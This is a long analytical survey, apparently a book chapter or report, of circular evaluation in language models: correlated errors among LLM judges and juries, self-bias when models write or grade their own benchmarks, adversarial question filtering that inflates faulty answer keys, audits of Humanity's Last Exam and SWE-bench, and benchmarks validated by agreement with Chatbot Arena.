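A similarity of 0 means two models agree no more than expected of unrelated models with the same accuracy, and 1 means they agree completely. Nine judge models marked other models' written answers to difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for the models' real accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%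 on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama scored 51%.

The problem also affects newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a collection with known preferences. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

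Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the correlation between the judges' errors. If 4% of the labels were wrong, three strong judges would all appear to fail on those pairs. If each judge had a measured error rate of 8%, the wrong labels alone would produce a correlation of nearly 0.5, even if the judges' real mistakes were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that adding label errors barely changed the correlation among their weaker judges, but those judges made many more mistakes of their own. On a second dataset, about safety, the three strong judges were right only 71% of the time and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. Wrong labels would have to be very common to explain that result. The judges may instead share a view of what is safe that differs from the annotators'.

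### Panels of judges

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed replacing a single large judge with a panel of smaller, varied models. A majority vote is very accurate if the judges are better than chance and their errors are independent. If the errors are correlated, a standard formula estimates how many independent judges the panel is worth:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

A panel of *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured ρ at 0.391 for nine models from seven families, on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was therefore worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6.

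The panel agreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time. On two related tasks, it scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below its best member. More complex vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

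Kohli argues that this doesn't contradict the original proposal, which showed that panels beat the average judge. An evaluator without human labels doesn't know which judge is best, so a panel can still be a sensible choice, but agreement among its nine judges shouldn't count as nine separate confirmations. In some of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, treating every vote as independent evidence produced a statistically significant winner in 28% of samples where a test that allowed for shared errors found none.

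Mixing judges of different abilities seems to help more than mixing judges from different companies. In the RewardBench experiment, errors correlated at 0.42 between strong judges from different companies and at 0.40 between Gemini models, but at only 0.07 between strong and weak judges. Adding five weaker open models to six strong ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, although GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. On the safety dataset, the enlarged panel was the most accurate of those tested.

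Even switching to a different kind of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster, and found that the two made many of the same errors. The study could not establish whether this came from similar training, a shared tendency to read instructions literally, or unwritten scoring conventions that the human raters followed. In the last case, even independent judges could make the same mistake, because they had all received the same incomplete instructions.

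## Models that write the tests they are ranked on

Many developers now use a language model to write the benchmark as well as grade the answers. This costs little and works for any subject or language, which is useful when human-written tests become too easy for new models within months. But if developers use the benchmark to rank the model that wrote it, that model can gain an advantage in three ways. It may write questions on topics and in a style that it handles well. If it also writes the reference answers, its mistakes go into the answer key, and it gets credit for repeating them. If it also grades the answers, self-preference can raise its score further.

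### Separating the author from the judge

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), Xu, Agrawal and colleagues measured the first and third of these advantages separately. They used translation, which needs no answer key if the scorer can compare a translation directly with the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 translated into English from Bemba, Luo, Aymara and Kurdish, under three conditions:

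1. Each model wrote 200 texts per language for all three to translate, and a version of MetricX that needs no reference scored the translations.
2. The texts came from FLORES-200, a collection written by people, and each model scored all the translations from 1 to 6.
3. Each model both wrote the texts and scored the translations.

The researchers ranked the three translations of each text, with 1 as the best rank, and averaged the ranks. They then calculated

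self-bias = (model's average rank on its own benchmark) − (its average rank on the other two models' benchmarks)

A negative number means that the model ranks itself higher than its peers do. These are the average ranks from the third condition:

| Translator | Gemini's benchmark | GPT's benchmark | Claude's benchmark | Average of the two peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 | 1.48 |
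| GPT | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.52 |
| Claude | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 | 1.67 |

Every model came first on the benchmark it wrote. Claude did so even though it came last on both of the other models' benchmarks. Gemini also had the best average on the other models' benchmarks, so it may have deserved first place on its own.

The peers aren't neutral, however. When GPT's benchmark moves GPT up, it moves Gemini and Claude down, so even a fair model would seem to favour itself if its peers were biased. The numbers are good evidence that at least one model favours itself, but measuring each model's bias exactly would take human ratings of the translations, which Xu and colleagues didn't have.

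Comparing the three conditions gives a rough idea of where the bias comes from:

| Condition | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the texts, MetricX scores | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| People write the texts, model scores | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Model writes the texts and scores | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

MetricX and Gemini both come from Google, but a constant bias toward Gemini in MetricX's scores couldn't explain the first row. MetricX scored the translations of all three models' texts, so the subtraction would cancel out that bias.

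All three models were significantly more biased when they did both jobs than when they only wrote the texts, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. This is less clear from the second row, where Gemini and GPT were more biased when they only scored than when they did both. Scoring looks like the larger source of bias, since also writing the texts seems to have made only Claude more biased. The texts differed, though, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

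### Why a model's own texts suit it

Xu and colleagues attribute the bias from the texts to the texts' uniformity. The prompts asked for a range of topics, lengths and styles, but each model's texts still resembled one another. The researchers used chrF to compare each text with the five most similar ones from each model. GPT's Bemba texts had an average similarity of 37.8 to one another and about 32 to the other models' texts.

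About 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT's got stuck repeating themselves, while none of Claude's did. In one Aymara text about mobile phones, Gemini repeated the same word dozens of times, then translated the whole string as "carrying out various other activities". Gemini was somewhat better than the others at removing the repetition when it translated its own texts. In Gemini's Bemba texts, the repetition remained in 81% of Gemini's translations, 87% of GPT's and 95% of Claude's.

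A model may also avoid writing what it can't translate. When Gemini had to supply a reference translation with each Bemba text, its MetricX error score was 2.7, compared with 8.5 when it wrote only the text. The scoring didn't use the reference, so having to write one seems to have led Gemini to choose easier material. The effect was much smaller for GPT and Claude.

To reduce the bias, the researchers kept only the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts. Compared with a random 50, this cut the bias under MetricX by just under a fifth for Gemini and GPT, and removed Claude's, which was already small. When the models also did the scoring, Gemini's bias fell by about a quarter, but GPT's and Claude's hardly changed, because more varied texts can't correct bias in the scoring.

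The bias mostly disappeared when the models translated from English into Bemba or Aymara. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the models' more varied writing in English. But the scoring bias also disappeared in this direction, and people had written the texts used to measure it, so uniform texts can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps a model misreads a Bemba sentence the same way when translating and when grading, so its mistranslation looks faithful.

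### Mistakes in the answer key

A similar problem arises when a model writes an answer key. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, studied this with multiple-choice questions and used human-made benchmarks for comparison. Since some tests are harder than others, they first divided a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a set of reference models:

relative score = model's accuracy / average accuracy of the reference models

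self-bias = (relative score on its own benchmark) − (relative score on a human-made benchmark)

Suppose a model scores 80% on its own test, where the reference models average 64%, and 69% on the human test, where they average 60%. Its relative scores are 1.25 and 1.15, and its self-bias is the difference, 0.10. A positive self-bias means that the model does better on its own test than on the human test, relative to the reference models. Seven models had an average self-bias of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

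The researchers then changed one part of the benchmark at a time:

| Source of the advantage | What the model was tested on | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | Human questions with the model's own key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of topics | Its own questions, with o3-mini rewording and answering them | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Writing style | Human questions in the model's own wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |

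Wrong answers account for 67% of the three effects' total in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. In mathematics the effects add up to 0.137, which is more than the overall bias, so they overlap. The figure for topics is less certain than the others because it relies on annotations from OpenAI's o3-mini instead of humans.

Yuan and colleagues also prove that, on average, models do at least as well against their own keys as against one another's. Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model *i* gives answer *y* to a question. If the model writes the key and then answers independently, the two match with probability Σ pᵢ(y)². With *T* models, the average advantage of using one's own key over that of a randomly chosen model is

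advantage = (1 / 2T²) Σ [pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y)]²

where the sum covers every pair of models and every answer. For example, suppose one model answers "yes" 90% of the time and another 30% of the time. They match their own keys 82% and 58% of the time, an average of 70%, but match each other's only 34% of the time. A randomly chosen key gives an average of 52%, so the advantage is 18 percentage points. The correct answer appears nowhere in this calculation. The advantage is zero only if the models all answer alike, and in that case another model's key would inflate their scores just as much as their own.

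### Pooling several authors

SILENCER is also the name of the researchers' remedy, in which several models build a benchmark together:

1. The models share their lists of topics before writing questions.
2. They reword one another's questions.
3. Each model reconsiders its answer key after seeing the others' answers and reasoning.
4. The method combines the benchmarks, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the combined results.

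Across three tasks and two ways of generating questions, this reduced the average self-bias from 0.113 to about 0.01 and raised the correlation with scores on human-made benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833. The higher correlation is important because the drop in self-bias could come from spreading the bias across models, since each model wrote only a fraction of the questions in a pooled test.

Most of the improvement seems to come from pooling. In mathematics, the first three steps lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Pooling the benchmarks then lowered it to 0.022, and the weighting lowered it further to 0.014. Reconsidering the answer keys raised their accuracy only from 87.7% to 89.2%, as judged by o3-mini. The weighting treats the models' consensus as a substitute for the truth, so, like a panel of judges, it can't correct mistakes the models share.

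A statistical test suggested that two of the seven models had already seen material from the human benchmark for mathematics. That exposure would raise their scores on it, hiding some of their self-bias and making the other models' self-bias look larger.

### Tests with little sign of self-bias

A model-written benchmark doesn't always favour the model that wrote it. *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 to write programming tasks, then tested newer models by running the code they produced. Two people reviewed each task without knowing which model had written it. Models had no statistically significant advantage on tasks from their own family, and the model rankings on the three generators' tasks correlated at 0.91 or higher. In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), none of the four model families came first on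 the test it had written.

Giving the model that writes the test less freedom may also help. In *SOMA* (2026), a video benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash only fills in fixed question templates, and the correct answers come from existing annotations of the videos. Large differences in ability can outweigh bias. When Xu and colleagues had Gemini, GPT and Claude write and score the test, all three ranked three weaker open models in the same order. A test written by a model is least trustworthy for comparing that model with close rivals, which is often the comparison developers want.

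### An answer key checked by the models it grades

Developers who can't afford human experts sometimes use models from several companies to try to show that their benchmark isn't circular. In *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini write 57,750 questions with reference answers in nine fields of engineering. They tested seven models on about a tenth of the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3 compared each response with the reference answer and scored it from 1 to 5. GPT-5 came first with an average of 4.48, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 4.31 and DeepSeek V3.1 with 4.30.

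OpenAI made the generator, the winning model and one of the judges, as well as GPT-5.1, which spot-checked the dataset. Naser and colleagues argue that the generator, tested models and judges "share no training pipeline", but GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini very likely share some of their training.

GPT-5 may still have won on merit. The ranking stayed the same whichever judge the researchers used, which is evidence against favouritism by a single judge. However, all three judges worked from the same reference answers, so switching judges can't reveal an advantage that comes from those answers. Scoring the models again with a second set of references, written by Claude or DeepSeek, could reveal such an advantage.

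The researchers also argue that mistakes in the reference answers affect all models equally and so don't distort the ranking. SILENCER's results suggest otherwise, since a wrong reference answer does the least harm to models that make the same mistake.

Naser and colleagues draw their main evidence for the reference answers from the tested models. GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek all scored at least 4 on 68.8% of the questions. They take this as a sign that those reference answers are sound, reasoning that at least one of the three models would have diverged from a wrong answer and lost marks. These leading models scored 3 or less on only 1.7% of the questions, which they treat as an upper limit on the share of reference answers that GPT-5 Mini made up. Smaller models beat the leading ones on fewer than 0.1% of the questions.

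This is circular because the tested models' high scores are used as evidence that the answer key is right, but those scores are only credible if the key is right. The check can catch mistakes by GPT-5 Mini that stronger models avoid, but not errors they all share, because models that repeat such an error are marked correct and the question counts as confirmed. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong and the leading models repeat the mistake in 70% of those cases, the check could flag at most 1.5% of the questions as having wrong answers. A result of 1.7% therefore doesn't rule out an error rate of 5%.

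How often strong models share a mistake depends on the subject. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gave the same questions to four models from different companies. The four never all chose the same wrong answer on problems from two mathematics competitions, but they did on 3.0% of the questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and 14.3% of those in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. No check based on agreement could have flagged these cases. The MMLU-Pro figure is probably high for ERI, because multiple choice makes wrong answers more likely to coincide and the panel got only 46% of the questions right. Some of the "wrong" answers may also be mistakes in the key.

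*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) is more cautious about the opposite case, in which models unanimously disagree with the answer key. This happened on 134 of 1,500 image questions. The paper calls these questions only candidates for correction, because when two of its models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time.

### Giving the witnesses a reason to object

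*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also uses the tested models to check the answers, but rewards them for finding mistakes. Eight models each wrote 44 mathematics questions with answers. A question stayed in the test only if its answer survived criticism from all the other models. Critics had to make a specific objection, such as a counterexample or a faulty step, which is easier to check than a whole solution. Other models then voted on each criticism, and people spent about 90 hours settling the cases where the vote wasn't unanimous.

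The resulting ranking agreed fairly well with those from three human-written mathematics tests (Kendall's tau of 0.66 to 0.71). It is better evidence than high scores alone, since each answer had to withstand an attempt to refute it. But Marro and colleagues acknowledge that surviving criticism doesn't prove an answer correct. An error goes unchallenged if every critic model makes the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer. Even when a critic does object, no person reviews the criticism if the voting models are unanimously wrong about it.

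The researchers also checked whether pairs of surviving answers to the same question contradicted each other, which would mean at least one was wrong. They found contradictions in 4.2% of pairs overall, but in at most 0.4% of pairs from leading models. They take this as a sign that fewer errors go undetected as models improve. It could also mean that leading models' remaining errors are more alike, since two answers with the same mistake don't contradict each other.

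### What a human-checked sample would add

Naser and colleagues plan to have experts check part of ERI. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, a study of Icelandic benchmarks by Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), shows what such a check can find. Three of the researchers examined 250 question-and-answer pairs that Gemini 1.5 Pro had generated from Wikipedia, and judged fewer than half valid. One question asked for the parents of a man whom the accompanying article never mentioned. Crowd workers had earlier rated a sample from the same benchmark 2.68 out of 3, but they rated only its fluency.

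A similar benchmark that GPT-4o generated and people then corrected was much better, though it still had errors. The reviewers knew which benchmarks were synthetic, and they counted language errors as well as wrong answers. ERI's error rate could be far lower, especially because ERI is in English.

For ERI, the experts would need to review answers that earned high marks as well as apparent failures, because a shared mistake would be hidden among the high marks. Reviewing apparent failures can reveal when a model has lost marks unfairly. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts reviewed 152 such cases from three physics benchmarks and blamed the benchmark or its grading in 148 and the model in four. Having a model choose suspicious questions for experts to review, as in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), saves work but could miss shared mistakes.

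A random sample avoids this problem and needn't be large. If experts checked 200 reference answers from the 68.8% of questions that the leading models seemed to confirm, and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of that group were wrong. Like the experts who write nuggets, they should work out their own answers before seeing the model's. If they found errors, they could check whether GPT-5 repeated them more often than Claude and DeepSeek did, though this would probably take a larger sample.

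## Test questions kept because current models fail them

Benchmarks written by people can also depend on the models they test. Many developers show each candidate question to existing models and keep it only if the models fail. This practice, adversarial selection, makes a test harder and keeps it useful for longer, but it also creates a loop:

```
GPT-4o  →  choice of questions  →  GPT-4o
```

Keeping questions because current models fail them lowers those models' scores, whereas in most of the earlier cases a system's influence on its own evaluation raised its score. The lower scores make the test look harder than it is and exaggerate the improvement when a newer model takes it.

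### How the filters work

An early version of the method filtered wrong answers instead of whole questions. *SWAG* (2018), a multiple-choice test about what happens next in a video, used a language model to generate wrong endings. It then repeatedly replaced the ones that a combination of four simple classifiers could spot from stylistic clues such as length and word choice. This reduced the classifiers' accuracy from 60% to nearly chance. *SWAG*'s successor, *HellaSwag* (2019), used much stronger models to write and filter the endings.

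*Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool particular models. Each question asks whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers collected the questions in three rounds and trained a new model after each. The question writers tried to fool BERT-Large in the first round and the stronger RoBERTa-Large in the other two.

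*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Question writers saw answers from four OpenAI models and could keep a question only if at least one answer was incorrect. For most of the project, all four models were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, the team replaced one with GPT-3.5 to make the questions slightly easier.

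*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter rule for its 2,500 expert-written questions. The team tested each candidate question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also tested text-only questions on o1-mini and o1-preview. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. The team logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed and went to human reviewers.

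### Low scores by construction

Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of the questions that experts submit. If the test's developers keep only the questions it fails, it will score zero on the finished test. A model that correctly answers only 20% would also score zero if the developers used it to filter the questions instead. In practice, scores are slightly above zero because a model may answer the same question differently the next time.

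When Humanity's Last Exam came out, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design, but they also present them as evidence of a significant gap between models and experts. These four scores are weak evidence of that gap, because the questions had been screened to remove ones these models could answer, which would have produced low scores however large the gap was. Grok 2 wasn't used in the screening, so its score of 3.0% is better evidence that the questions were hard for models of that generation.

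The filter also complicates comparisons with newer models. On the text-only questions, o3-mini scored 13.4% and o1 scored 7.8%. The filter had already removed most of the questions that o1 could answer, but not those that only o3-mini could answer. But o3-mini's lead came largely from mathematics and physics, and o1 did better in the humanities, so the models also have different strengths. The launch results don't show how much of the gap came from the filter.

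### The penalty for being the filter

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this penalty by using each of 18 language models as the filter in turn. They filtered the evaluation questions of four existing datasets with an algorithm called AFLite:

1. Train the filter model on a small part of the dataset's training questions, then use it to convert every question into a list of numbers.
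2. Train many simple classifiers on these numbers, each on a different random part of the training questions.
3. Remove the evaluation questions that most of the classifiers answer correctly.
4. Repeat until there are few easy questions left to remove.

The researchers then tested all 18 models on the remaining questions. They trained the tested copies separately from the copies used as filters, so the two sets shared only their original pretraining.

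On MNLI, a dataset with the same kind of questions as ANLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. Filtering made the test harder for every model, especially the one used as the filter. No model moved up in the ranking when the researchers used it as the filter. Models typically dropped several places, apart from the weakest, which had little or no room to fall.

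The ranking of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. Some of this is probably noise. With strong filters, all the MNLI scores fell between 35% and 45%, so a few questions could move a model several places.

ANLI showed a similar penalty. In the second and third rounds, most models performed at chance, but RoBERTa-Large, the model the question writers had tried to fool, scored markedly below chance. Random answers would score at chance, so a lower score suggests that the questions were selected against the model. Phang and colleagues could test only two of the models used to collect such datasets, so they don't draw strong conclusions from this part of the study. All 18 models were small by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the penalty may be different for today's models.

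Wei and colleagues checked whether SimpleQA's filter penalized OpenAI's models by testing Claude models, which had no part in the filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 38.2%, so the test was hard for Claude too. The filter could still have put GPT-4o at a smaller disadvantage, since Claude was right more often on the questions each model attempted (44.5% against 38.0%). But Claude declined to answer 35% of the questions, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and may have skipped the ones it was least sure of.

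### Why faulty questions survive

A filter that keeps only the questions a model fails also tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Suppose experts submit 100 questions, 10 of which have wrong keys, and the model is marked wrong on all 10 and on 18 of the other 90. The filter keeps 28 questions, and the share with wrong keys rises from 10% to 36%.

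In general, if a share *e* of the submitted questions is faulty and the model fails a share *f* of the sound ones,

faulty share after filtering = e / (e + (1 − e) × f)

The share of faulty questions grows as models improve. If a model failed only 5% of the 90 sound questions, an average of 4.5 of them would be kept alongside 10 faulty ones, so about 69% of the kept questions would be faulty.

Phang and colleagues found a related pattern in MNLI and a similar dataset, SNLI, where five people had labelled each question. The stronger the filter model, the less these people agreed about the questions that remained. Some of those questions may have been mislabelled, and others may have been ambiguous or just difficult.

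The filter for Humanity's Last Exam reduced 70,000 attempts to 13,000 questions, so it could have multiplied the share of faulty questions by up to 5.4. If 5% of the attempts had wrong answer keys and all of those passed, they would have made up 27% of the questions sent to reviewers. This estimate is rough because the attempts may include several versions of the same question. The reviewers could then have caught the mistakes, but Phang and colleagues' worry about contentious labels applies here too, because the organisers didn't expect reviewers to verify solutions that would take more than five minutes to check.

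### What audits of Humanity's Last Exam found

In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to check the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam against published literature. About 29% were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

Phan and colleagues responded with their own review. Experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18% of a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions, and on 15.4% of a sample from the whole exam. Each question had several reviewers, and its author could reply to objections. If one reviewer's objection had been enough to count a question, the 18% would have risen to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. Phan and colleagues argue that one reviewer can easily miss an obscure paper that supports the answer. Even 18% is high for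 an answer key, although disagreement doesn't always mean that the key is wrong.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through all 2,500 questions. They confirmed 668 as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions affected only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which plays no part in scoring. To measure the effect on scores, the team separated out the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed:

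| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The gains over all questions are about a quarter as large as the gains on the changed ones. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, about a quarter of the text-only questions must have had a change that could affect scoring. After revision, these questions were slightly to considerably easier for the models than the exam as a whole, as we would expect if wrong answer keys had let easy questions through the filter.

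This audit may be circular too. The team had several leading models attempt each question eight times, compared their answers with the key, and used models to suggest repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but if the models' answers swayed them, the new keys would raise the models' scores whether or not the keys were right. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen3-Max, but that model gained about as much as its rivals, so there is no sign that the revisions favoured it. However, mistakes that all the models share would have raised every score if they entered the new keys.

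### Failed tasks in SWE-bench

In SWE-bench, models try to fix real problems in open-source software, and automated tests check the result. Model failure was not a criterion for choosing the tasks. An audit that looks only at failed tasks can still find a high concentration of faults, because models are more likely to fail a faulty task than a sound one.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a 500-task version of SWE-bench that engineers had already screened. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full set. The true share could be higher, since the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks.

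The most common flaw was a test that required details missing from the task description. One task was to make a program read Python's type hints, but the tests failed any solution that didn't include a function named "get_annotation". A model that failed all 82 flawed tasks could score at most 83.6%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In at least one case, it recalled the relevant software release in its written reasoning. Gains near the top of the leaderboard may therefore partly reflect contamination.

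OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

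The best model passed 80.3% of these 731 tasks, so it failed about 144. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, the model must have passed at least 105 of those. Some broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. The worked example's assumption that models fail every faulty question therefore doesn't always hold. Adversarial selection would remove many of the lenient tasks, but an audit limited to failures would miss them. Correcting only the tasks that models failed would also tend to raise scores, because the undeserved passes would remain.

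### The case for filtering

Benchmark developers filter out questions that current models answer correctly because old tests stop distinguishing between models. Phan and colleagues point out that leading models score over 90% on MMLU, once a demanding test of general knowledge. When every model gets nearly everything right, a few questions decide the ranking, and the answer key may be wrong for some of them.

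Removing easy questions lets reviewers spend their time on questions that can separate the models, but it doesn't by itself provide more information. Suppose two models both answer 900 easy questions correctly, and one gets 60 of another 100 right while the other gets 40. They score 96% and 94% on the full test, and 60% and 40% on the hard part, but the difference is 20 questions either way.

A filtered test may not separate current models at first. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress. A year later, scores on Humanity's Last Exam ranged from about 20% to 40%. Zhai and colleagues' revisions did not change the order of the seven models in their main results, except to separate two tied models slightly. The faulty questions lowered the scores a lot but barely affected the ranking, so the exam was more reliable for comparing these newer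 models than for measuring how far they were from a perfect score.

### Safer ways to select questions

Using filter models from several companies spreads the penalty, as Humanity's Last Exam did with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Phang and colleagues suggest combining varied models for this reason, but note that it wouldn't solve the problem of contentious questions. It can even make faulty questions more common, depending on the rule. Here is the earlier example with two models that each fail 20% of the sound questions, independently of each other:

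| A question stays if | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| At least one model fails | 32.4 | 10 | 24% |
| The first model fails | 18 | 10 | 36% |
| Both models fail | 3.6 | 10 | 74% |

Real models share many errors, so the figures for two models would be closer to the figure for one. Still, answers need much more careful checking when questions are kept only if every model fails them.

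SimpleQA used the more lenient rule. It also kept a question only if a second person, without seeing the first person's answer, gave the same one. A third person then answered a random sample of 1,000 questions, and the results suggested that about 3% of the questions were faulty. Even so, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reported incorrect labels, duplicates and an unbalanced choice of topics, and published a cleaned set of 1,000 questions. Haas, Yona and colleagues work at Google, whose Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on the new version, so an audit by people who don't develop any of the tested models would be more convincing.

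Audits also have to continue after release. Phan and colleagues paid for reports of errors and announced a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling. If developers use newer models to filter the new questions, each update will also need an audit, because a larger share of the questions that pass a stronger filter will be faulty.

Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not judging a test's difficulty by the scores of the models that filtered it. Developers could also publish a control set, a random sample of the submitted questions that goes through the same human review but skips the model filter. Suppose a new model beats one of the filter models by 15 points on the filtered test and by 5 on the control set. The extra 10 points could come from the filter or from the new model's greater strength on hard questions. Testing an older model that is about as capable as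 that filter model but had no part in the selection would help show which.

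## Benchmarks and models that validate one another by agreement

Developers have to show that a benchmark's scores are meaningful, even when its questions are sound and its answer key is correct. They usually do this by running the same models on the new benchmark and an established one, then checking whether both rank the models in a similar order. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, call this benchmark agreement testing. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 35.2% of the articles compared their benchmark with others that measure something similar.

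Comparing a new benchmark with an established one is useful only to the extent that the established one is valid. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that researchers have properly validated few benchmarks, if any, so the makers of a new benchmark can only compare it with one that may itself be invalid.

### Benchmarks that stand in for Chatbot Arena

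Many of these comparisons ultimately rely on Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena where anyone can type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes are new human judgments, so they can serve as an independent reference. But they take time to collect, and developers wanted a quick test that would predict the result.

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both have a language model compare a system's answers with those of a fixed reference model. Arena-Hard, described in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), uses 500 requests from arena users and costs about $20 to run. The paper reports 90.8% agreement with the arena, on a measure that allows for uncertainty in the rankings. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrected AlpacaEval's judge for its preference for long answers, which raised the correlation with the arena from 0.94 to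 0.98 across 38 models.

Such figures became a reason to use the benchmarks. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024), for example, used AlpacaEval and attributed its popularity to the 0.98 correlation. Developers of later benchmarks claimed that theirs agreed with the arena even better than AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard did. All these benchmarks use the arena as their standard. If length or a confident tone sways its voters, a benchmark can agree with them perfectly only by rewarding the same things.

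A high correlation can also hide a bias towards a few models. *LiveBench* (2024), whose answers a program can check, correlates at 0.91 with the arena and 0.88 with Arena-Hard. Yet two GPT-4 models did substantially better on Arena-Hard than on LiveBench, probably because GPT-4 was Arena-Hard's judge.

### Training on the arena

Developers whose models take part in the arena receive the requests that users send them, and can train on those requests. Since Arena-Hard's questions come from the same users, this creates a fork:

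```
Chatbot Arena  →  training data            →  new model
Chatbot Arena  →  questions in Arena-Hard  →  new model
```

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how much training on arena data helps. Several of them worked at Cohere, a company that enters its own models in the arena. The team trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps and varied only the share of training data that came from the arena. They used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers on Arena-Hard with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

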